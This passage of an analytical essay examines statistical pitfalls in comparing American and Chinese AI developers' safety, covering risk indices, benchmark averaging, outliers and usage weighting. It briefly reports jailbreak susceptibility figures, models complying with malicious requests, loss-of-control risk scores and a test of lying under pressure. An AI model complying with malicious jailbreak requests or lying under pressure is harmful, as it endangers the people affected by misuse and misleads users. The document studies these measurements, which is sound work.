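Finally, an analyst can plot capability and safety on two axes instead of combining them. A buyer would look for models that no other model beats on both. Someone worried about misuse would look for models on the risk frontier, meaning that no other model is both more capable and less safe. A's model beats B's on both axes, so a buyer would choose A's. But both models are on the risk frontier, A's because it is more capable and B's because it is less safe, and the plot doesn't rank them. Readers have to decide how to weigh capability against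 safety, which makes the result harder to put in a headline but keeps that choice visible.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that uses both approaches. The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human control). In each domain, Concordia gives models a Capability Score and a Safety Score, then combines the two into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety. It also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score.

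The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in every domain:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

Capability seems to be much of the explanation. The top score on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, and the top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Most of the models on the risk frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models scored about the same as other models on safety but far higher on capability.

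Safeguards were also uneven. Concordia tested models against 31 jailbreak methods, and only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100. Only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* lists coverage of the platform in the South China Morning Post (twice), People's Daily and other outlets. A reader could easily conclude from the first report that Chinese models had come to match American ones in risk. Whether that conclusion is right depends on which statistic is used to compare them.

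The table above gives the maximum for all developers together, so it doesn't show which country's models reached it. The results for model families are more useful. The Risk Index of xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risks. Each country therefore had at least one family with a fast-growing risk, but in different domains. This gives some support for saying that neither country's riskiest models are reassuring, but it doesn't show that they are equally risky.

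The family results suggest that a match between national means would hide large differences between model families. GPT and Claude had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, while Grok did not, so an American mean would depend heavily on how many models from each family the analyst counted.

Trends over time give yet another result. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, then declined. If anything, this would suggest that these three prominent Chinese model families were becoming less risky at the time, though a falling index can still be higher than a stable one.

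The report found that open-weight models were generally on par with proprietary ones in both capability and safety, except that they scored notably lower in biological risks. This parity is between forms of release, not countries. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American open-weight model, while Alibaba, a Chinese company, offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

The 2026 reports make a single risk score for each country even harder to defend. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the first-quarter report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Three of the platform's four domains concern misuse. If safety scores rose by 8 points in those three and stayed flat in the fourth, loss of control, an equally weighted average would rise by 6 points, though nothing would have improved for a reader who worries mostly about loss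 of control.

In July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It summarised the update in August with the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold", whereas the first report had found increases of 17 to 50 percent over a year. Models improved quickly in 2026, so a sharp rise is believable, but new tests or a new formula can also change an index even when the models stay the same. Scoring the 2025 models under version 2.0 would give a consistent baseline for measuring the rise. National comparisons need the same care, since a threshold affects the country with the most capable models first. Its risk can jump in one quarter while the other country's appears not to move, even if both are improving at the same rate.

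### Safety tests that partly measure capability

A test with "safety" in its name may be measuring capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis to summarise each model's results on standard capability benchmarks in one number, then checked how closely safety benchmark results tracked that number across models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, and also with the computing power used in training. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

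Some of the correlation between capability and safety scores arises because better understanding can make a model safer. A model needs to know facts to avoid repeating falsehoods, and it needs to understand a request to notice that it is harmful. But if scores on a test rise whenever models become more capable, the test can't show whether a developer worked on safety specifically, and a country whose models are some months behind will score lower for that reason alone.

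Newer results are mixed. For five of the six models (all but Meta's), the HELM Safety averages from November 2025 have a correlation of about 0.5 with Epoch AI's capability scores. Without Grok-4, which was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much less safe, the correlation rises to 0.9 (own arithmetic, with either of two versions of DeepSeek's R1). A correlation that depends so much on one model can't support a firm conclusion. Concordia's finding about reasoning models points the other way, because their capability rose without a corresponding change in safety. On ELBench, the models with the best safety scores tended to do worse on basic teaching. The problem Ren and colleagues described therefore has to be checked test by test.

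Tests of dangerous capabilities have the opposite bias. A weak model can't build an exploit, so a country whose models are behind will look safer on these tests. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of its time because it had the lowest score on the centre's risk index, an average of six tests. The centre keeps that index separate from its leaderboards for text and vision, so readers can check whether a model with a low risk score is simply weak. Claude Opus 4.5 was not weak. It scored 149.93 on Epoch AI's capability scale, higher than DeepSeek's V3.2 (144.60) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (145.05).

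Matching models by capability makes comparisons between countries fairer. CAISI's 2025 evaluation allows a rough match because it included gpt-oss, whose larger version scores 139.64 on Epoch AI's capability scale, slightly below DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 141.75. In the jailbreaking test, R1-0528 complied with nearly all the malicious requests. If gpt-oss fell within the much lower range that TechRepublic gave for the American models, it resisted the jailbreak far better than a DeepSeek model of about the same capability, and DeepSeek's lag in capability can't explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that OpenAI put more work into safeguards.

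Matching models by capability is a way to compare developers' effort, but it doesn't show which country's current models pose more danger, because people will use the models that exist, whatever their age.

### Best models and average firms

Claims about the capability gap between the two countries usually compare each side's best model. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites both an estimate by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the lead is six to nine months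 and a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Stanford's is about the gap in quality, while the others are about the gap in time, and a small gap in scores can take months to close. The British figures also leave out closed Chinese models. But all the claims are mainly about the leading models.

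Comparisons of safety usually average across firms instead. The next table shows what difference this makes for six firms with both a 2025 model on Epoch AI's index and a grade in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

| Firm | Model | Capability (Epoch AI) | Safety (FLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 2.31 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 2.67 |
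| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.42 | 1.17 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 144.60 | 1.02 |

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the gaps between the countries are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Rule | US lead in capability | US lead in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on each measure | 8.7 | 1.65 |
| Mean of the firms | 5.9 | 1.06 |
| Firm with the most capable model | 8.7 | 1.10 |

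Both gaps shrink by about a third when the analyst uses mean scores instead of the highest scores. In the first row, the two American numbers describe different firms, because the most capable model is Google's and the best safety grade is Anthropic's. The third row avoids this problem by taking both numbers from the firm with the most capable model in each country.

Someone who took the capability gap from the best models and the safety gap from the averages would report 8.7 and 1.06. For these six firms that is close to the third row, so mixing the conventions does little harm. With other firms it can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows:

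| Firm | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 80 |
| A2 | 90 | 80 |
| B1 | 95 | 80 |
| B2 | 60 | 40 |
| B3 | 60 | 40 |

Country B's best model is only 5 points behind country A's on capability, while B's average safety score is 53, against 80 for A. A reporter could truthfully write that B has almost caught up on capability and remains far behind on safety. But B's one strong firm is as safe as A's firms, and the two firms that lower B's average are far less capable. Readers of the report would wrongly infer that B has a model nearly as capable as A's best and much less safe.

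FLI doesn't grade Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2 Thinking. Pairing a capability lag based on Moonshot's models with FLI's average for Chinese firms therefore combines one firm's capability with the safety grades of three others.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* combines safety and capability more soundly, because both claims rest on the same model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on capability and far behind the frontier on safety. The headline then extends the result from one model to all open-weight AI. Part of the argument does apply to all open-weight models, since no developer can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. But that is as true of gpt-oss as of GLM-5.2, so it counts against open release in either country. The rest of the argument depends on the model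 and the test, as CAISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2 showed.

The units of such a pair also differ, and converting them doesn't work. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average FLI score of the five American firms rose by 0.026 points. At that rate, China, which was 1.04 points behind in July 2026, would need 40 years to reach the American average (own arithmetic). That figure isn't credible, because DeepSeek could gain more than 0.1 points by publishing one document. Measuring lag in months makes sense for capability because the leading country's scores have kept rising, so at some earlier date it scored what the other country scores now. American safety scores barely moved that year, so there may be no such date for safety.

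## Averaging firms into a country, and the effect of outlier firms

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the mean score of the American firms is 1.78, but no American firm scores close to that. Three score above 2 and the other two score 1.32 and 0.65. An analyst could just as well describe each country by its median, its best firm or its worst firm. The table compares these summaries, again counting Google DeepMind as American. (The summaries, gaps and shares in this section are own arithmetic from published scores.)

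| Summary | US (five firms) | China (three firms) | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Median | 2.01 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Best firm | 2.66 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Worst firm | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The United States leads on all four, but its lead is about ten times as large between the best firms as between the worst.

Another option is to compare every American firm with every Chinese firm. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, and the American firm scores higher in 13 of them (87 percent). The exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and Alibaba. This share is easy to interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen American firm outscores a randomly chosen Chinese one. But it ignores the size of each lead, so Meta's 0.44-point lead over Z.ai counts as much as Anthropic's 1.78-point lead.

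### Removing firms from the average

A leave-one-out test shows how much each firm affects the gap:

| Firm removed | US mean | Chinese mean | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Meta | 1.90 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| xAI | 2.07 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| Z.ai | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.78 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
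| DeepSeek | 1.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

No single firm accounts for the American lead. xAI affects it most, and removing xAI makes the lead larger. The Google DeepMind row shows that counting the company as British would hardly change the comparison.

Removing several firms from one side has a much larger effect. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American mean is (1.32 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.99 and the lead drops to 0.25. That remaining lead comes entirely from Meta, because xAI scores below the Chinese mean. Most of the American lead therefore comes from three companies, but this test removes the best American firms and no Chinese ones. Removing the best firm from each country leaves a lead of 0.90, and removing the worst from each leaves 1.19.

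*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a method for finding how few observations must be dropped to reverse a study's conclusion. In a study of small loans in Mexico, dropping one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. The method is approximate, because trying every subset of a large data set would take years. Eight firms have only 256 subsets, so an analyst can try them all. The smallest set whose removal puts China ahead in the FLI result contains four of the eight firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta), which leaves xAI's 0.65 against a Chinese mean of 0.74.

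### A benchmark on which the order reversed

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) overall scores depend heavily on company policies and disclosures. FLI also uses AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 harmful requests in 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. A model's AIR-Bench score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. FLI collected the first set of scores below in November 2025 and the second in May 2026.

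| Firm | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 0.71 | No result |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.78 |

In November the American mean was 0.74 and the Chinese mean 0.61. In May they were 0.83 and 0.86.

| Summary | US lead, November 2025 | US lead, May 2026 |
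|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.129 | −0.028 |
| Median | 0.190 | −0.045 |
| Best model | 0.140 | −0.010 |
| Worst model | −0.080 | −0.010 |
| Pairs in which the US model scores higher | 10 of 15 | 3 of 12, with one tie |

The November lead depended much more on a few models than the lead in FLI's overall scores does. Without Claude and GPT-5, the American mean falls to 0.617 and the lead to 0.01. Removing just two of the eight models, the two weakest Chinese ones, reverses the order, because only Alibaba's Qwen is left and its 0.79 is higher than the American mean. One of those two, GLM-4.5-Air, could reasonably be left out because it was smaller than Z.ai's flagship at the time.

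By May the Chinese models were ahead on every summary. The three lowest-scoring models in November came from xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and all three firms scored much better by May. DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, so the Chinese mean rose more.

There are reasons to doubt the new Chinese lead. Google's total of 0.77 is inconsistent with its scores in the benchmark's four broad categories, which are all between 0.81 and 0.85, because an average can't be lower than all of its parts. A total within that range would cut the Chinese lead to between 0.01 and 0.02. Meta's model has no result, and it would have had to score 0.97 to bring the American mean level with the Chinese one, or roughly 0.9 if Google's total is corrected.

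China's lead also depends on one model, GLM 5.1. Without it, the Chinese mean drops to 0.82 and the United States is ahead by 0.01. GLM 5.1 has the highest score on AIR-Bench, 0.94, but its HELM Safety results are weaker. It scored 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests are blunter, and 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises unnecessary refusals. AIR-Bench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Excessive refusal could explain GLM 5.1's scores on AIR-Bench and XSTest, but not its score on SimpleSafetyTests, so one of the tests may also be faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* entry now lists the benchmark as saturated, which is another reason to give little weight to a gap of two or three points.

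### Differences within each country

FLI's scores for the five American firms span 2.01 points, almost twice the gap between the national means. The three Chinese firms span 0.41. One way to compare the differences within countries with the difference between them is to calculate how much of the total variation lies between the countries:

between-country share = Σ n × (country mean − overall mean)² ÷ Σ (firm's score − overall mean)²

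n is the number of firms in a country. The first sum runs over countries and the second over firms. The share would be 100 percent if all firms within each country scored the same, and zero if the national means were equal. For the July 2026 index, the overall mean of the eight firms is 1.39 and the share is 2.04 ÷ 4.72 = 43 percent. Differences among the American firms make up 54 percent of the variation, and differences among the Chinese firms make up 2 percent.

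FLI's appendix has two more benchmarks that allow the same calculation. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and related qualities. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six tests, including one for whether a model lies under pressure and one for whether it refuses hazardous virology questions.

| Measure | Between-country share | Ahead on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety dashboard, May 2026 | 44% | US |
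| FLI overall score, July 2026 | 43% | US |
| AIR-Bench, November 2025 | 12% | US |
| AIR-Bench, May 2026 | 4% | China |
| TrustLLM, May 2026 | Under 1% | US, by 0.002 |

A model's country of origin is therefore almost no help in predicting its TrustLLM score and very little help in predicting its latest AIR-Bench score, but it is a good deal more useful for the other two measures. The dashboard result shows that the American lead isn't confined to policies and paperwork, although Alibaba's dashboard average is missing one of the six tests.

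### Why a standard error means little here

Researchers who compare two averages usually report a standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one random sample to another. The usual formula is

standard error = √(s₁² ÷ 5 + s₂² ÷ 3)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the American and Chinese scores. For FLI's July scores this gives √(0.641 ÷ 5 + 0.055 ÷ 3) = 0.38. With so few firms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the American lead would run from about 0.06 to 2.03, as if the true lead might be close to nothing.

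That formula assumes the eight firms are random draws from a much larger population, but there is no large population of frontier developers. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, discuss data sets that include every unit, such as all 50 American states. If the aim is only to find how the average differs between two groups of those units, the difference can be calculated exactly and "the standard error should be zero".

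When the data include only part of the population, their formula multiplies each country's term by the share of firms that nobody observed:

variance = (s₁² ÷ 5) × (1 − 5 ÷ N₁) + (s₂² ÷ 3) × (1 − 3 ÷ N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of firms in the two countries. If FLI's five American firms are the whole American frontier, and the Chinese frontier consists of the nine leading developers that China Economic Review lists, the first term is zero, the second shrinks by a third, and the standard error falls from 0.38 to 0.11.

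Even 0.11 is hard to justify, because FLI picked its Chinese firms mainly for their capability rather than at random. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses an invented population of six units, three of them observed, to show that without an assumption about how those three entered the sample, the data can't rule out any value for the population's mean. FLI's scale runs only from 0 to 4.3, but if the six ungraded Chinese developers could score anything in that range, the Chinese mean could still be anywhere from 0.25 to 3.11.

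That range is too wide to be useful. For China to match the American average, the six ungraded firms would have to average (9 × 1.784 − 2.22) ÷ 6 = 2.31, slightly more than OpenAI's 2.28. The highest score for any Chinese firm in the last three editions was Z.ai's 1.12 in December 2025. The six are very unlikely to average twice that, so the American lead on FLI's criteria probably extends to firms that FLI doesn't grade.

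Some uncertainty remains even when every firm is in the data. A different panel would have given different grades, but outsiders can't estimate how different without seeing the individual reviewers' marks. If AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts were independent, a score of 0.86 would have a margin of error of about 0.009 either way, which is much smaller than the error in Google's total.

A causal claim is also uncertain even with complete data. Abadie and colleagues distinguish how two groups differ from what would happen if a unit changed groups. FLI's scores show that Meta outscores Alibaba, but nobody can observe how Meta would have behaved as a Chinese company. A crude check is to reassign the country labels at random. Of the 56 ways to choose three firms from the eight, only three give a mean as low as China's 0.74. Such a low mean would therefore be unusual if country and score were unrelated,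 but the check doesn't show whether the cause is regulation, money, the age of the firms or FLI's choice of criteria.

### Averages that limit the effect of extreme firms

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that outliers can dominate a mean, while a median ignores how far apart the scores are. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), a paper on comparing algorithms, recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters. The interquartile mean can detect an algorithm's improvement from far fewer runs than the median needs.

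The trimmed mean works less well for countries because they have so few frontier firms. A quarter of five American firms is 1.25, so the analyst drops one from each end and gets (2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32) ÷ 3 = 1.87. A quarter of three Chinese firms is 0.75. If the analyst rounds that down to zero, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean, 0.74, and the American lead is 1.13. If the analyst rounds it up to one, only the median firm is left, at 0.87, and the lead is 1.00.

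Trimming outliers doesn't necessarily make a conclusion more robust either. In one study that Broderick and colleagues re-examined, it didn't reliably make the result less sensitive to dropping a few more observations.

Another way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to report the share of firms above a threshold. Doing this for every possible threshold gives a performance profile. These are four points from the profile of FLI's July scores:

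| Threshold | US firms at or above it | Chinese firms at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.7 (D-) | 80% | 67% |
| 1.0 (D) | 80% | 0% |
| 2.0 (C) | 60% | 0% |

China does not have the larger share at any pass mark, so choosing a different one could not reverse the order. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. On AIR-Bench in November 2025, the order depended on the pass mark. At 0.45, all three Chinese models and four of the five American models passed. At 0.70, the same four American models passed, but only one Chinese model did.

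### Are xAI and Anthropic exceptions?

Under a common rule, a score is an outlier if it is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) below the lower quartile or above the upper one. For the American firms in the July index, the quartiles are 1.32 and 2.28, so an outlier would have to score below −0.12 or above 3.72. Neither xAI nor Anthropic comes close. On AIR-Bench in November, the lower limit was 0.425, so xAI's 0.40 was narrowly an outlier. With five firms, this rule gives only weak evidence for or against calling a firm an outlier, and the better arguments concern what the firms do.

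FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company's programme for rewarding outsiders who report flaws excludes model behaviour and AI safety. xAI also didn't answer FLI's survey this time, although it had answered every earlier one it received. Someone who wants to know what to expect from a typical American developer could fairly say that xAI is a misleading example.

But leaving xAI out would discard one of the firms that matter most for the risk of misuse. An attacker can choose which company's model to use, so good safeguards at Anthropic don't prevent anyone from using Grok. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading American models varied more than a hundredfold, and argues that the least secure model sets the risk. This argument applies to xAI in particular because its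 models are also capable.

The case for excluding Anthropic from the US average is that one careful company can make a whole country look careful. Its policies protect people who use Claude, but not users of other American models. But a leading company can also influence its competitors. One FLI reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, Anthropic affects safety well beyond its own products, and stricter commitments from it might spread too. That would be a reason to report Anthropic's score separately. Including it in an average doesn't measure its influence on other firms, which would show up in those firms' own scores.

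The American mean is 2.07 if an analyst drops only xAI and 1.57 if they drop only Anthropic. The difference of 0.50 is larger than the range of the Chinese firms' scores. An analyst could defend either choice, so readers need to know whether the analyst chose before or after seeing the result.

### Deciding on exclusions before seeing the results

Drug trials have strict rules about outliers, because a company could make an ineffective drug look useful by leaving out certain patients. In its guidance on trial statistics, the FDA, the US drug regulator, tells researchers to plan for outliers in the protocol, before they know which patients received the drug. Under the guidance, a rule for outliers should not favour one treatment group in advance. If the protocol has no such rule, researchers should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outlier's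 effect, then discuss the differences.

According to the guidance, excluding patients who turn out not to meet a trial's entry criteria also avoids bias only if researchers measured the criterion before assigning treatments, can detect violations objectively, check every patient equally closely and exclude everyone who violates the criterion. FLI's capability requirement is a kind of entry criterion, and FLI broke the last condition by keeping DeepSeek in the index. To its credit, FLI made that exception before its reviewers graded any firm, but DeepSeek's earlier grades were already public. Nobody who publishes an index twice a year can be fully blind to how the firms are likely to score. The best available protection is to base exclusions on something other than safety scores, such as capability or sales, and to keep the same rule for several editions.

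Even a rule based on capability can depend on very small differences in rankings such as Arena's (formerly Chatbot Arena). *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes on that site could change which model came first. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000. A rule that admits only the ten highest-ranked models should therefore specify in advance how to treat a firm that narrowly misses the top ten.

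If nobody fixed a rule in advance, an analyst can follow the FDA's fallback and publish the result for all firms alongside the results with each firm removed in turn. For the FLI index, the analyst would report an American lead of 1.04, with a range from 0.83 to 1.33. For AIR-Bench in May 2026, the analyst would report a Chinese lead of 0.03, with a range from a Chinese lead of 0.07 to an American lead of 0.01, which is too close to say which country is ahead.

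## Weighting firms by how much their models are used

The FLI and AIR-Bench averages counted every firm equally, which suits a question about how a country's developers behave. A usage-weighted mean is a better guide to how safe the AI is that people actually use. If x is a firm's safety score and s is its share of the country's use, with the shares adding up to 1, then

usage-weighted mean = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

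The same number can be split into two parts:

usage-weighted mean = unweighted mean + Σ (s − 1/n) × (x − unweighted mean)

The sum runs over the n firms, comparing each firm's share with an equal share and its score with the average score. It is positive if safer firms tend to have larger shares and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. The economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes introduced this decomposition in a 1996 study of American makers of telecommunications equipment. They wanted to separate the productivity of the average plant from the tendency of more productive plants to produce more.

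Country A in the opening example had firms with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30 and a usage-weighted mean of 48:

| Firm | Score | Share of use | Share − 1/3 | Score − 60 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 0.20 | −0.133 | 30 | −4 |
| A2 | 60 | 0.20 | −0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.267 | −30 | −8 |

The products add up to −12, so weighting by use lowers the country's score from 60, the average across its firms, to 48. The score falls because most people use the lowest-scoring firm's models.

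The split helps readers interpret changes over time. If A1 and A3 swapped market shares, the weighted mean would jump from 48 to 72, although no firm had changed how it builds or tests its models. A price cut could cause such a swap. If every firm improved by 5 points and the shares stayed the same, the weighted mean would rise only to 53. Both changes make the AI people use safer, but only the improvement within firms is evidence that developers are doing better work.

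### What counts as use

Nobody measures all use of AI, so an analyst has to pick a proxy. Two of the common ones come from websites for developers. OpenRouter gives them access to models from dozens of companies through one service, and counts tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for download. The proxies put different Chinese developers in front:

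| Measure | Leading Chinese developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly app users | ByteDance | How often people use the app, and AI built into other apps |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | DeepSeek | Chat apps, private servers and developers' own services |
| Requests on OpenRouter | DeepSeek | The same, plus the size of each task |
| US business spending on open models | Moonshot | Free use and consumers |
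| Downloads from Hugging Face | Alibaba | Closed models, and what people do after the download |

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only one weekly total out of four or five, so OpenAI's lead in monthly users is probably larger than 1.2 to 1.

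*QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives counts of AI users in China for September 2026 from the data firm QuestMobile. ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million. These add up to 700 million, but QuestMobile counted only 546 million users of stand-alone AI apps in total, so many people use more than one. It also counted 639 million users of AI features inside other apps and 783 million users of phone makers' assistants, and these groups overlap too. An analyst who doesn't know which models run those features can't assign their users to a developer.

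User counts also ignore how much each person uses an app. According to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), the average DeepSeek user opened it 65.9 times that month, while the average for Qwen was below 20. DeepSeek therefore had about 123 million × 65.9 = 8.1 billion uses, and Qwen had fewer than 158 million × 20 = 3.2 billion. Of these two apps, Qwen has 56 percent of the users but at most 28 percent of the uses. (Weighted means, shares and break-even weights in this section are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

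The order changes again for office work. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reports that Qwen's office product had 46.7 million users in October, compared with 19.3 million for Doubao's. But QuestMobile's September figure for the Qwen product was 7.9 million. The October figure combines several kinds of device, so wider coverage may explain part of the sixfold rise.

OpenRouter continuously publishes rankings of models by tokens used, and they change so fast that weights from July 2026 would have been badly out of date by September. In late July, ChinaTechNews' *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026) listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 first with 9.77 trillion tokens, followed by DeepSeek V4 Flash with 7.3 trillion and Tencent's Hy3 with 4.9 trillion. The Future of Life Institute grades neither Xiaomi nor Tencent. By September 6, MiMo-V2.5 had dropped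 to tenth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 2.35 trillion tokens, and a newer Tencent model was first with 14.7 trillion. In the week ending November 22, a DeepSeek model led with 65 trillion.

That November ranking comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026), which reports 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, a ratio of almost six to one. These totals seem to cover only the nine most-used models. The whole platform processed 210 trillion tokens that week, so Chinese models had at least 53 percent of the total, and American models could have had anywhere from 9 to 47 percent, depending on who made the rest.

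A token count also gives agents a lot of weight. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like human users. Agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so text the model reads made up 99 percent of their tokens. In November, agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens, 54 percent of spending and 21 percent of requests. An analyst who weights by tokens is therefore mostly counting old text that agents reread, and the amount of that text has little to do with how often something could go wrong.

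**Requests.** Counting requests avoids this problem but counts an agent's attempt to break into a network the same as a one-line question. It also changes which firms get the most weight. ChinaTechNews' July article lists market shares of 27 percent for Google, 25.4 for DeepSeek, 14.5 for OpenAI, 5.3 for Qwen, 4.3 for Anthropic and 3.4 for Xiaomi. Yet Xiaomi's model led the token ranking, and Google had no model in the top ten. The article calls these shares of tokens, but OpenRouter says its market-share chart counts requests, which would explain why the shares don't match the token ranking.

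Closed models received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter in November, even though open-weight models handled 78 percent of the tokens in the last full week. Weighting by spending therefore favors expensive American models more than weighting by tokens does. It also changes the order of the Chinese firms. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) describes a survey of 400 American business decision-makers for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in which Chinese models received 89 percent of the companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi had 61 percent, DeepSeek 15, Z.ai's GLM 11 and Qwen 3.

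**Downloads.** *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Qwen can lead in downloads and still account for only 3 percent of American spending because companies like Airbnb run it on their own servers without paying Alibaba.

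Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. These shares are a poor measure of how much each country's models are used. Nobody can download Claude or Gemini, so weighting firms by downloads would give Anthropic a weight of zero. A download also counts once whether someone deletes the file the next day or uses it to serve a million customers.

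### National means with real weights

Two of these sources cover FLI-graded firms in both countries. The user counts include OpenAI and Google in the United States and Qwen and DeepSeek in China. OpenRouter's July market shares include those four and Anthropic. The table applies both sets of weights to FLI's July 2026 scores and the May 2026 AIR-Bench results. It treats OpenAI's weekly user count as if it were monthly.

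| Weights | US, FLI | China, FLI | US, AIR-Bench | China, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, every scored firm | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| App users, autumn 2026 | 2.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OpenRouter requests, July 2026 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Weighting firms by use increases the American lead on FLI's scores from 1.04 to about 1.5 or 1.6. On AIR-Bench, it turns a Chinese lead of 0.03 into an American lead of 0.03 or 0.04.

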